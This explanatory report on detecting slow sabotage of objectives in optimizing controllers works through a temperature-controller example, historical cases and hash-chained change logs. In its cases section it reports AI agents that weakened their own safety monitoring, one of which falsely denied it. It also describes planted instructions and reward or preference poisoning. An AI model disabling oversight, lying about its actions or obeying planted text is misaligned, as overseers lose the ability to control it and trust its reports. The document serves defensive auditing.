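# Detecting slow sabotage of the objective in a deployed optimization system

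## What slow sabotage of an objective is

Much of the software that runs buildings, factories and online services chooses its actions by optimization. People define what counts as a good result, and the software searches for the action that scores best under that definition. The definition is called the *objective*, and it includes everything that determines how the software ranks actions, whether weights, targets, limits, a reward signal or written instructions. People revise objectives often, usually for good reasons. *Slow sabotage* is a series of deliberate harmful changes, each small enough to pass as a routine revision or ordinary wear, that together make the system pursue a different goal.

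A controller sabotaged in this way still optimizes as competently as before, but for the wrong objective, so an engineer who looks for a broken part will not find one.

### How an optimizing controller works

In each cycle, the controller predicts the outcome of each available action, scores those outcomes by the objective, and carries out the action with the best score.

Model predictive control (MPC) follows that cycle almost exactly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes the steps: measure the state of the system, compute the best sequence of actions over a limited stretch of the future, apply only the first action, then measure again and start over. Discarding the rest of the plan lets each new measurement correct the next one. Chemical engineers adopted MPC in the 1970s, partly because they could include safety limits, such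 as a maximum temperature, directly in the optimization problem. Other optimizers only give advice. In November 2026, the chemical company Evonik described one, in use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp, that recommends operating points balancing product specification against energy use, while a human operator makes the final decision.

In reinforcement learning, the controller learns from a reward, a number that arrives after each action, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring higher rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, and stores it in a large set of learned parameters. Even if the reward formula fits on one line, the policy usually doesn't, and nobody can work out the objective just by looking at the parameters.

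A controller can also take its objective in plain language. Engineers ordinarily encode objectives and constraints by hand and tune the penalties, as *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) notes, whereas a language model can work from a written description and adopt a revised procedure without anyone rewriting the algorithm. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) distinguishes two arrangements. In one, language-model agents write a conventional MPC controller, which then runs without them. In the other, the model itself selects and commits the schedule of household appliances. An auditor should find out which arrangement is in place, because the objective is in code under the first and in prose under the second, where editing one sentence can change it. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research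 on heating and cooling and found that direct control by language models was still rare. Among 66 studies published up to March 2026, it found four pilots, two of them from a project in which a model issued temperature settings in a real office, and no sustained deployment.

### A temperature controller

The smallest example with all the necessary parts is a controller that holds a room near a target temperature. At every moment it incurs a cost:

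cost = q × (deviation)² + r × (effort)²

Deviation is the distance from the target in degrees, and effort is the heating or cooling applied. The weight q sets how much deviation matters, and r sets how much effort matters. Gammelli and colleagues give the general solution for problems of this form, which control engineers call the linear quadratic regulator. The best effort opposes the deviation in proportion to its size, with a strength K that follows from the weights. For the simplest room, whose temperature changes only when heat flows in or out, their equations reduce to K = √(q/r), so K depends only on the ratio of the two weights.

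Now suppose someone cuts q by 2%, thirty-four times in a row. This leaves 0.98³⁴, or about 50%, of the original weight. K falls with the square root of q, to about 71% of its original value. Suppose also that a steady heat loss had been holding the room 1 degree below target. The controller's push is proportional to the deviation, so with a weaker K it takes a larger deviation to offset the same heat loss, and the room now settles about 1.4 degrees below target. No single cut moved the temperature by more than 0.015 degrees, which is much less than the effect of opening a door.

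### Four places where the objective can shift

The thirty-four cuts were made in the most obvious place, the *weights and targets*. In most controllers these are plain numbers in a configuration file. Because K depends on q/r, raising r has the same effect on K as lowering q, so an auditor who tracks only one weight can miss the shift entirely. For a controller directed in words, this category also includes the instructions.

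*Limits* override every weight, because an MPC controller searches only among the states and actions that they allow. If someone lowers the maximum heater power, nothing changes on a mild day, but the room fails to warm up on the coldest days of the year. Loosening a limit can have no effect for even longer, until the best-scoring action lies beyond the old limit.

Sabotage can also target the *measurements or rewards* that the controller reads. If the thermometer reads one degree high, the controller will hold the room one degree too cold, even with q, r and the target exactly as approved. The written objective has not changed, but the effective target is one degree lower. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is corrupting the reward. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a biased reward redirects learning while the environment stays the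 same, so nothing looks unusual in the plant itself. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) calls reward corruption a critical vulnerability, but it also draws on work showing that some decision problems resist it whatever the learning algorithm. For one mathematically tractable class, it determines exactly which problems can be attacked.

The *learned parameters* are the hardest of the four to inspect. They include the controller's model of the plant and any trained policy. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) formulates an MPC problem as a cost, a model of the dynamics and a set of limits, then considers an attacker who distorts what the defender believes about the model parameters or outside disturbances. This raises the system's cost without changing the cost function. For example, a predictive controller whose model overstates the heater's power will tend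 to plan too little heat. If a policy is trained, an attacker can also corrupt its training data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists research on corrupted rewards, actions and environments, and itself studies corruption of the human preference judgements that developers use to train language models. A policy that learned from the wrong reward has to be retrained, because restoring the right reward does not repair it.

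### Who could do it

The plainest case is an insider, a process engineer or operator whose job includes changing these numbers. The insider does not need to break in, and knows which explanations the reviewers accept. An intruder has to get in first, and may then alter the measurements or the control code, as the Stuxnet worm did in its attack on Iranian uranium centrifuges. A supplier never needs to enter the site, because the company running it installs the supplier's sensors, software updates and pre-trained models as finished units and can seldom see what changed inside them.

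The newest possible source of slow sabotage is an AI agent with permission to tune the system. In November 2026 Siemens extended an engineering agent to SIMATIC PCS 7, a control system for chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants, where the agent explains and checks existing control logic and builds new control modules. Products like this bring AI agents into the systems where engineers set objectives. Such an agent might make a harmful series of changes because its training left it with a goal its operators do not share, or because someone steered it through the text it reads. Neubauer and colleagues found that language models for heating and cooling take in manuals, work orders and operators' notes, and that few designs check where this material came from or guard against planted instructions. An agent may also be tuning toward a carelessly chosen metric, which is not sabotage but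 could leave much the same log of changes.

### Why the objective has to change

Approving an objective once and forbidding any further change would prevent anyone from sabotaging the weights, but the controller would soon be wrong even without sabotage.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, list three sources of change. First, conditions change as seasons pass, hardware ages and markets shift. Second, the controller's own actions change its environment. For example, a ride-sharing system that assigns a driver to a passenger also relocates the driver. Third, goals change when the people in charge revise their priorities, regulators rewrite rules or engineers update safety constraints. Behdin and colleagues single out changes in goals because designers impose them on purpose, even when the plant and its surroundings stay the same.

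*Retuning* is the honest counterpart of slow sabotage, an authorised change to the objective to fit new equipment, prices, rules or goals. Some systems change too often for a committee to meet about each change. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that Behdin and colleagues examine, takes one and a half to two hours to release a model and collect the data for the next, which comes to a dozen or more updates a day. These updates change the learned parameters but not the reward formula, though an objective can shift through the learned parameters too. The paper argues for more adaptation of this kind on commercial evidence. Cursor Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted 28% more of those they saw, the kind of gain an operator gives up by banning change.

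Suppose the price of heating doubles in the temperature controller example. A sensible operator would double r, the weight on effort, and K would fall to 71% of its old value. The room would settle 1.4 degrees below target, just as it did after the thirty-four cuts to q. An investigator therefore can't tell from the final settings alone whether anyone did wrong, and also needs to know whether the price really doubled, who made the changes, and what reasons they gave at the time.

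### Why approving changes one at a time misses their sum

Most organisations review changes, usually by checking whether each step is reasonable given the current state of the system. All thirty-four cuts pass that check. A rule that sends any change above 5% to a senior engineer would never fire if each cut is measured from the previous value. If the change is measured from the original q, the rule fires on the third cut, when the weight has dropped by 5.9%.

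Safety engineers also see this pattern where there is no saboteur. *Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) defines creeping change as an accumulation of small, often unnoticed changes that add up to a significant one. The combined change has not been risk assessed because no single moment called for an assessment. One of the paper's cases is the British Nimrod aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing fourteen people. Fuel leaks on the fleet had risen fourfold since 1983, to around forty a year, and nobody had plotted the trend.

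The same thing can happen to an objective. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Automated evaluations and a small user trial had given good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The case shows that individually sound approvals can add up to an objective that nobody would have approved, although it is not an example of slow sabotage, because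 the changes arrived together and were made in good faith.

In principle, the remedy is to compare each new version with an old one that somebody examined properly. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, says a manufacturer may make many small software changes without fresh clearance. Each time, though, it must compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version, not with the previous release, and it should apply again once the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the threshold for new clearance. The last cleared device serves as an *approved baseline*, the version last examined and signed off as a whole. A *fixed reference* is a standard of comparison that stays at the approved baseline until someone deliberately renews it.

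A *rolling reference*, by contrast, is a standard of comparison re-estimated continually from recent data. It suits a plant that ages and a climate with seasons, but it also adjusts to gradual sabotage. If the cuts to q came weekly and the reference were the average of the previous four weeks, q would never be more than about 5% below the reference, even as half the original weight was removed.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (1999), combined a rolling baseline with a fixed limit. Its rule let a plant make a change without prior review if the change raised the calculated radiation dose from an accident by no more than 10% of the margin between the current value and the legal limit. Each new value becomes the baseline for the next change, so seven changes of the maximum size would use up 52% of the original margin. No plant may exceed the legal limit without review, and for some accidents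 a lower guideline value applies. A weight like q has no comparable limit unless somebody sets a minimum in advance.

### Other terms

The statistics and security engineering of the subject bring some vocabulary of their own.

- *Change-point detection* covers the statistical methods that decide when the process producing a stream of data has changed. *CUSUM*, the cumulative sum test, is one of them: it adds up small deviations in one direction and alarms when the total passes a threshold.
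- The *false-alarm interval* is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed.
- A *residual* is the difference between what a model of the process predicts and what the instruments measure.
- *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how fast data from one distribution give evidence against another. For distributions P and Q it is the average of log(P/Q) over data drawn from P. It is zero when the two are identical, and a small value means that an observer needs many observations to tell them apart.
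- A *tamper-evident log* is a record whose construction lets a reader detect any later alteration or deletion of an entry.
- *Reference scenarios* are a fixed set of test inputs that an operator puts to the controller repeatedly to see whether its choices have changed.

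## Recorded cases and how they came to light

None of the cases below fully matches the definition of slow sabotage, but they include some of its features, such as damage spread over years, symptoms mistaken for ordinary problems, or a saboteur who was authorized to make changes. The most useful details for an operator are the explanation people first accepted and what later made them doubt it.

### Stuxnet

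Stuxnet was malicious software that interfered with the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz between about 2007 and 2010. Each centrifuge separated uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas in a thin rotor, and the plant ran them in groups of 164, called cascades. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) studied the code alongside the plant's design and found two very different attack routines, both aimed at the rotors.

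The older routine raised the gas pressure by letting gas into a cascade but not out. While it ran, the control-room screens looped 21 seconds of normal readings. Langner also infers, with some uncertainty, that the routine recalibrated the pressure sensors. The plant's pressure controllers would then have read any pressure as normal and kept the relief valves shut. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates that a single run could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or about 18%, if the centrifuges at the gas inlet survived.

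The later routine, which Langner dates to 2009, changed the rotor speed instead. It commanded an increase from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it commanded the rotors to slow almost to a standstill and then return to normal speed, which took fifty minutes in all. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) puts the wait between attacks at 27 days, so the interference took up about 65 minutes in every 54 days.

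Stuxnet's speed increase of one third was far outside normal operation. The harm was gradual only because the attacks were short and rare, and because nobody can predict when a stressed rotor will crack. The thirty-four cuts to the temperature controller were different, because each change was tiny and permanent.

Langner argues that the attackers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment. The IR-1 centrifuge came from a European design about forty years old, and Iran had never managed to run it reliably. Failures were so common that official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008 show a control screen with grey dots marking centrifuges out of service. The pressure routine closely monitored pressures and the condition of the centrifuges, and Langner infers from this that the attackers were trying to avoid catastrophic damage. Solidified gas would have wrecked hundreds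 of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers could then have found the cause fairly easily. The speed routine left the plant's protection system working, although the attackers already had code that could interfere with it.

Destroying the centrifuges all at once would also have gained the attackers little. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about four thousand and had another five thousand in stock. Langner estimates that losing every working machine would have delayed the programme by no more than two years, about the same delay he attributes to Stuxnet. The steady, unexplained breakage also made the engineers doubt their own competence.

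Some of the evidence conflicts with the idea that the attackers meant to disguise damage as wear. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that the pressure could rise fivefold before the routine stopped, enough to bring the gas at the rotor wall close to solidifying. It also sees the switch from pressure to speed as a sign that the attackers wanted to break more centrifuges than the first routine could. Albright and colleagues calculated that the top speed in the code was very close to the maximum that an IR-1 rotor can withstand. Any rotor that reached that speed would probably have flown apart, though fifteen minutes may have been too short to get there. Langner also thinks the attackers had become less worried about discovery by 2009. Disguised damage therefore fits the pressure routine better than the speed routine.

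It is still uncertain how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. Albright and colleagues report that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects the plant, told them that up to 10% might fail in a normal year, or roughly 220 every three months at a plant that size, so the losses were well above normal. A bad batch of parts could also explain the losses, but it would be odd for bad parts to run so long before failing. However, the researchers could not confirm that the plant used the kinds of motor drive the code checks for, and production of enriched uranium rose during the same months.

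Even less is documented about the earlier routine. When the plant first started up, as many as 20% of its centrifuges crashed. That is close to the damage expected from the pressure attack, but the Institute for Science and International Security notes that incompetent operation could have caused as much. Langner adds that nobody has published how many controllers were infected.

Stuxnet came to light through its code, not through the plant's own data. In 2007 an unidentified person submitted the early version to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, but nobody understood what it was. The 2009 version could spread by itself, using stolen digital certificates and previously unknown flaws in Windows. This was strange enough to attract attention, and in 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, came across it. The 2009 version still carried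 the unused code of the pressure routine, and Langner thinks the early version might never have been discovered without that leftover code.

Langner also describes a much simpler way to detect the attack. Experienced staff could have heard it if they had taken off their protective headsets in the hall, because 164 centrifuges sound different when they slow nearly to a stop and speed back up.

### fast16

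fast16 sabotaged calculations instead of machinery. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, disclosed it in April 2026, about twenty-one years after its authors compiled the core components in the summer of 2005. According to SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), it altered engineering simulation software so that the programs ran as usual but gave wrong answers. The researchers compared its search patterns with software of the period and found the best matches in three packages, which engineers used for crash testing, structural analysis and modelling water. They concluded that small, systematic errors in such calculations could slow a research programme, wear out engineered systems early or contribute to a catastrophic failure.

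*Fast16*, a follow-up by another security company, Symantec, confirmed that fast16 acted on two simulation packages, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and only during full-scale simulations of explosions that compressed a very dense material. Symantec concluded that the material was uranium and that the sabotage was almost certainly meant to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

Symantec's findings also show that the errors, described as small, could become large if engineers pushed the simulation far enough. fast16 scaled down certain outputs, including pressure, towards a minimum of between 1% and 42% of the true value, depending on the software version and the routine. In several routines the reduction started at zero and grew linearly with the density of the simulated material. Where it grew most steeply, a simulation that went a tenth of the way to the full reduction would still report about 90% of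 the true pressure, while one that went all the way would report a pressure that was far too low.

We can only guess how the engineers interpreted the results. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis written days after the disclosure, suggests that the tampering may have made materials look stronger than they were, so that a part would fail earlier than its designers expected. In Symantec's test, the simulated material compressed more than it should have. Symantec says it does not know whether the false results would have made a failed design look successful, made a good design look like a failure, or just produced a puzzling anomaly, but any of these could have delayed a weapon.

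The users may well have noticed that something was wrong. Because fast16 changed single outputs, those values would no longer have matched the quantities that depend on them, and an expert might have seen the mismatch. Symantec also found that the attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after covering a newer one. One possible reason is that the engineers blamed their strange results on a bug in the newer version and went back to the older one. fast16 covered up to ten versions, which suggests that the operation lasted for years.

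SentinelLABS points out that an engineer could have exposed fast16 by repeating a calculation on another computer, but also that fast16 could copy itself to other machines on the same network. An infected second computer would have given the same wrong answer, and the engineer would have taken the agreement as confirmation. Repeating a calculation or measurement is a useful check only if whoever corrupted the first result could not also corrupt the second.

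The public discovery of fast16 came from a search of old malware, not from a check at the target. SentinelLABS was looking for early uses of a particular scripting language when it found a file uploaded to VirusTotal nearly ten years before. Almost none of the antivirus programs there flagged it. A line of text in the file led to the sabotage component and its name, fast16, which had already appeared in a 2017 leak of US National Security Agency material. The leaked document listed drivers that the agency's operators might find on a target computer, and its entry for fast16 included the words "nothing to see here".

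### Maroochy Shire

Investigators of the sewage releases in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000 told sabotage from malfunction while the sabotage was still going on. Abrams and Weiss reconstructed the case from court records and other public documents in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation of radio-controlled equipment at the council's 142 pumping stations for the contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, and in January the council rejected his job application. From 9 February, pumps failed to run when they should, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. The faults lasted ten weeks and released some 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

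The system was new, so people first blamed installation errors. Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the water and sewage systems, later recalled that they changed their minds because the pumping stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself, even after staff had reinstalled all the software and checked the system. Reinstalling had returned the stations to a known state, so every later unexplained change stood out, as it would to an auditor with an approved baseline.

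Meanwhile, a Hunter Watertech employee named Yager had begun recording all traffic on the radio network. Corrupting messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, but the station was working properly and nobody had tampered with it. Yager changed its identification number to 3, so any further message from "station 14" had to be false. On 23 April, soon after an intruder had disabled alarms at four stations, police stopped Boden's car and found a laptop, a radio set to the council's frequencies and a control computer that belonged to Hunter Watertech. The laptop's startup and shutdown times were consistent with the attacks Yager had recorded.

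At the trial Boden argued that malfunctions or mistakes by council staff could have caused some of the messages, and pointed to identical messages sent from other addresses on the same day. The prosecution's witnesses explained that maintenance workers had sent those while trying to repair the damage. Anyone investigating a suspicious series of changes should likewise expect honest corrections to be mixed in with the sabotage, and they may look just like it. The court convicted Boden and gave him a two-year sentence, and he lost an appeal in 2002.

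### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression library included in many versions of Linux. In February 2024 one of its two maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, added a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's servers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the preparation back to October 2021, when Jia Tan sent in a first, harmless patch. More patches followed, and they look sound even in hindsight.

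In spring 2022, people whose email addresses appear almost nowhere else began complaining that the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over control. Collin, an unpaid volunteer who had written about his poor mental health, was already relying on Jia Tan's help. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could make changes directly.

The harmful change was sudden, but it came more than two years after the first patch. Jia Tan had spent about the first fourteen months gaining the authority to make it. Two changes from the summer of 2023 come closer to slow sabotage. One made the library choose its fastest routine at startup, and the other turned that feature off during automated testing. According to the timeline, each could be innocent alone, although together they prepared for the backdoor. A reviewer judging them one at a time would have had little reason to object.

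Andres Freund, a software developer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor about five weeks after its release. On test versions of Debian Linux, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and that a tool that checks programs for memory errors was reporting faults (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Others had already noticed the memory errors, but Jia Tan had passed them off as an ordinary bug and published a supposed fix. Freund at first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's own package, before tracing the problem to the original project.

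Freund found the backdoor by investigating a delay of half a second, which few organisations would have done. By then it had reached mostly pre-release systems. It would be unwise to count on such luck again.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that the dismissal took place in August and that ByteDance called rumours of 8,000 affected processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". The visible symptom was unstable training that fell short of expectations. *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (TechNode, 2024), citing a Chinese press report, adds that ByteDance's machine-learning team could not find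 the cause.

ByteDance and its former intern still disagree about how long the interference lasted. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (TechNode, 2024) reports that the company sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, over tampering in June and July 2024. The intern denied any involvement at the time. Two years later, in a podcast interview, the intern admitted to stopping a colleague's training jobs, but only about five times over some ten days, and rejected the word "poisoning". *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (Yang, 2026) reports this account and says that a court of first instance had awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan.

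Former colleagues responded with a long technical report on the day the podcast appeared. As summarised in Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the report says the interference began in March 2024 and continued until 30 July, when the colleagues caught the intern in the act. It also alleges that the faults imitated unstable hardware, a problem common enough that engineers could easily have accepted it as the cause. Huxiu warns that this is one side's account and that the intern had not yet replied to the details. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) looked into the report's signatories and found that their backgrounds lent it some credibility. ByteDance has appealed, and the case is still open.

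According to the colleagues, this was a campaign of nearly five months against the learned parameters of several models, disguised as hardware trouble, while the intern's account is of ten days spent obstructing one person's work in a fairly crude way. How long it lasted should be on record, and a tamper-evident log of each person's runs and changes would probably have settled it.

### Changes to the instructions and oversight of AI systems

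Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful contrast because the changes to it were abrupt and anyone could see the result. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without asking anyone. In May, someone edited the instructions again, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours. xAI said the edit had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's instructions and tighten control over who could change them.

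Both edits changed an objective directly, since an objective includes written instructions. A sentence or two was enough, which shows how little access such a change requires. People noticed both edits quickly because the effect was large and millions of users were reading the system's answers. A controller that sets temperatures or pressures has no such audience, and a series of milder edits to its instructions might not produce any single output that looked absurd.

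An AI agent can also weaken its own safeguards without anyone having planned it. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent incidents in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence in finishing a task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

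That doubt makes intent harder to judge than in Boden's case, where investigators could point to a grievance, stolen equipment and a laptop whose records matched the attacks. Even the company that trained an agent may be unable to say whether the agent was pursuing a goal of its own or reading too much into its instructions. The false denial is a reason not to rely on the agent's account, but it does not prove that the agent intended harm from the start.

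### Which cases altered an objective

Only the Grok edits plainly rewrote an objective, and they were neither small nor slow. Stuxnet is the next closest case. If Langner is right about the pressure sensors, it changed what the controllers measured, and its later version replaced the speed the operators had set. Boden changed pumping station settings that resemble targets and limits, but the stations followed simple rules and did not optimize anything.

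The remaining cases are analogies. fast16 corrupted a model that human designers relied on, much as someone might corrupt the plant model inside a predictive controller. XZ Utils had no objective to alter, but the case is relevant because of how an attacker earned trust. The ByteDance intern's alleged tampering would have affected learned parameters, but the available accounts describe damaged training, not models steered towards another goal. OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring around a system, not its objective.

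These are also only the cases that somebody found, often by accident. The early version of Stuxnet and the main file of fast16 both sat on VirusTotal for years before anyone recognised them. Freund caught the XZ backdoor because it slowed down logins. Sabotage with no such side effect is less likely to be recorded. The recorded cases therefore cannot show how common slow sabotage is, and they probably make it look easier to detect than it is.

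| Case | What changed | Size of the steps | How long it lasted | Innocent explanation | What exposed it | Was it an objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Gas pressure, later rotor speed | Large, but brief and rare | About 2007 to 2010 | Unreliable centrifuges | An antivirus company found the self-spreading version | Yes, through measurements and speed commands |
| fast16 | Results of engineering simulations | From slight to very large | Unknown, probably years | Software bug | Researchers searching old malware | No, but similar to corrupting a controller's model |
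| Maroochy Shire | Pump settings and alarms | Large enough to stop pumps | Ten weeks | Installation errors | Settings that kept changing, and recorded radio traffic | Partly, through settings |
| XZ Utils | A widely used software library | Harmless patches, then one backdoor | Over two years of preparation, then five weeks | Ordinary maintenance and bugs | Slow logins and memory errors | No |
| ByteDance | Training of AI models | Disputed | Ten days or nearly five months | Unstable hardware | Colleagues say they caught the intern in the act | Possibly, through learned parameters |
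| Grok | Written instructions | Large and abrupt | Hours, in the May case | An employee's well-meant edit, in the February case | Users who read its answers and instructions | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents | Safety monitoring | Not comparable | Two separate incidents | Excess persistence in finishing a task | OpenAI disclosed the incidents | No, the oversight around it |

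## Recording every change to the objective

Nobody can judge a series of small changes without a list of them and of the reasons people gave at the time. An operator who waits until something looks wrong will have to piece that list together from backups, emails and memory, so the recording has to start before anyone is suspicious. It takes five steps:

1. List everything that can change what the controller prefers.
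2. Send every edit to those things through one path.
3. Record each edit as it happens.
4. Keep the record where the people and programs that make edits cannot alter it.
5. Compare the configuration the controller is actually running with the record, on a schedule.

### The inventory

For the temperature controller, the inventory includes the weights q and r, the target temperature, the maximum heater power, the thermometer's calibration and the controller's model of the room. The inventory for a controller that learns also includes its reward code, training data and learned parameters. If a controller takes instructions in natural language, those instructions and every document it reads belong in the inventory too.

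*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, sorts the changes people make to AI systems into four layers. The first two are the model and the system around it (such as its tools, data sources and instructions). The other two are easier to forget. They are safeguards (such as filters and safety thresholds) and organisational arrangements (such as who oversees the system). These don't set a controller's objective, but they affect whether anyone notices when it changes. For example, if changes above 5% go to a senior engineer, that threshold belongs in the inventory too.

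Other systems can also supply part of the objective. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update to the first program shifts the scores, and the alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the second program. The inventory therefore has to include each outside source of numbers that the controller treats as given.

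### One path for every edit

Most controllers accept changes from several places, such as a configuration file, a wall panel, a maintenance laptop and the supplier's remote login. A log that covers only one of them will miss changes made through the others. Vitek Boden, for instance, sent commands to the Maroochy pumping stations from a car, using a compatible radio.

One solution is a small program that holds the only credentials the controller accepts for changes. It checks that someone has approved the edit, logs it, and then applies the new value. It also has to allow emergency changes. An operator might apply these first and get approval within a day, as long as the program still logs them immediately.

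The approval has to cover the exact change. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm says that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside. For one email, the agent's own log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. But the server that issues permissions has no grant for that recipient and that attachment, so the firm's claim fails. For the temperature controller, approving "comfort tuning" is also too vague. The approver should sign off on a named setting and its new value.

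Zhao also accepts approval in batches, because people who must confirm every action separately may start confirming without thinking. Batches also help against slow sabotage, because an engineer who asks to lower q by up to 10% over a quarter has to show the approver the total reduction.

### What an entry contains

The entry below is for the twelfth of the thirty-four cuts to q, assuming an approved baseline of q = 1.000. The names, reason and dates are invented.

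| Field | Entry 12 |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 January, 09:20 |
| Setting | q, the weight on deviation from the target |
| Old and new value | 0.801 to 0.785 |
| Change from previous value | −2.0% |
| Change from approved baseline | −21.5% |
| Author | J. Meyer, process engineer |
| Approver | R. Okafor, shift supervisor |
| Stated reason | Less frequent heater switching in mild weather |
| Predicted effect | Heater responds 1% less strongly; with the usual heat loss, room settles 0.011 degrees lower, or 0.13 degrees lower than at baseline |
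| Expiry | 31 March, when q returns to 1.000 unless someone renews the change |
| Hash of full configuration | A 64-character fingerprint of every setting in the inventory |
| Hash of previous entry | The fingerprint stored with entry 11 |

The change from the approved baseline is the most informative field here, and the one ordinary change records are most likely to lack. A supervisor has no reason to refuse a change recorded only as −2.0%, but will probably ask what the other eleven changes were for if the record also shows −21.5% from the baseline.

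A predicted effect is easier to check than a stated reason alone, because it can be compared with what happened. A drop of 0.011 degrees is too small to confirm with a room thermometer, but a good instrument can measure the cumulative drop of 0.13 degrees if its readings are averaged over a few weeks. If the room has instead become half a degree colder, something else has changed.

The expiry date matters because many honest reasons for a change are temporary. On that date, q should return to its baseline of 1.000, not its previous value. Otherwise, when entry 12 expired, q would return to 0.801, the result of eleven earlier changes that may also have expired. With a reset to the baseline, anyone who wants to keep the lower value has to justify the whole reduction from 1.000.

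The hash of the full configuration lets an auditor detect an entry that is true but incomplete. The auditor takes the configuration recorded at entry 11, changes q to 0.785 and computes the hash. If the result differs from the hash in entry 12, somebody also changed another setting, perhaps r.

### How hashes expose an alteration

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

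In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash depends on both its contents and the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, gives each row of its log a sequence number, the previous row's hash, and a new hash computed from those two and the row's contents. To verify the log, a program recomputes the hashes from the first row onward and reports the first mismatch.

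A toy hash makes the mechanism visible. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add 13 times the new value of q in thousandths, and keep the last three digits, starting from a previous hash of 0. For the first three cuts this gives:

- Entry 1: 0 × 7 + 980 × 13 = 12,740, so the hash is 740.
- Entry 2: 740 × 7 + 960 × 13 = 17,660, so the hash is 660.
- Entry 3: 660 × 7 + 941 × 13 = 16,853, so the hash is 853.

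Suppose someone later edits entry 1 to make the first cut look smaller.

| Entry | New value of q | Original hash | Hash after entry 1 becomes 0.990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 740 | 870 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 660 | 570 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 853 | 223 |

Nobody touched entries 2 and 3, but their stored hashes are now wrong as well. Correcting only the first hash, to 870, doesn't help, because entry 2 still depends on 740. (The toy version is easy to cheat, since other values of q can produce the same three digits. SHA-256 closes that gap.)

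Checking a chain means going through every entry, which is slow when a log has millions of them. A *Merkle tree* reduces the work. With four entries, the program hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single *root*. To prove that entry 1 is in the log, the log's keeper gives the auditor the hash of entry 2 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The auditor combines them with the hash of entry 1 and checks that the result equals the root. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which 3 kilobytes of proof were enough for a log of 80 million events.

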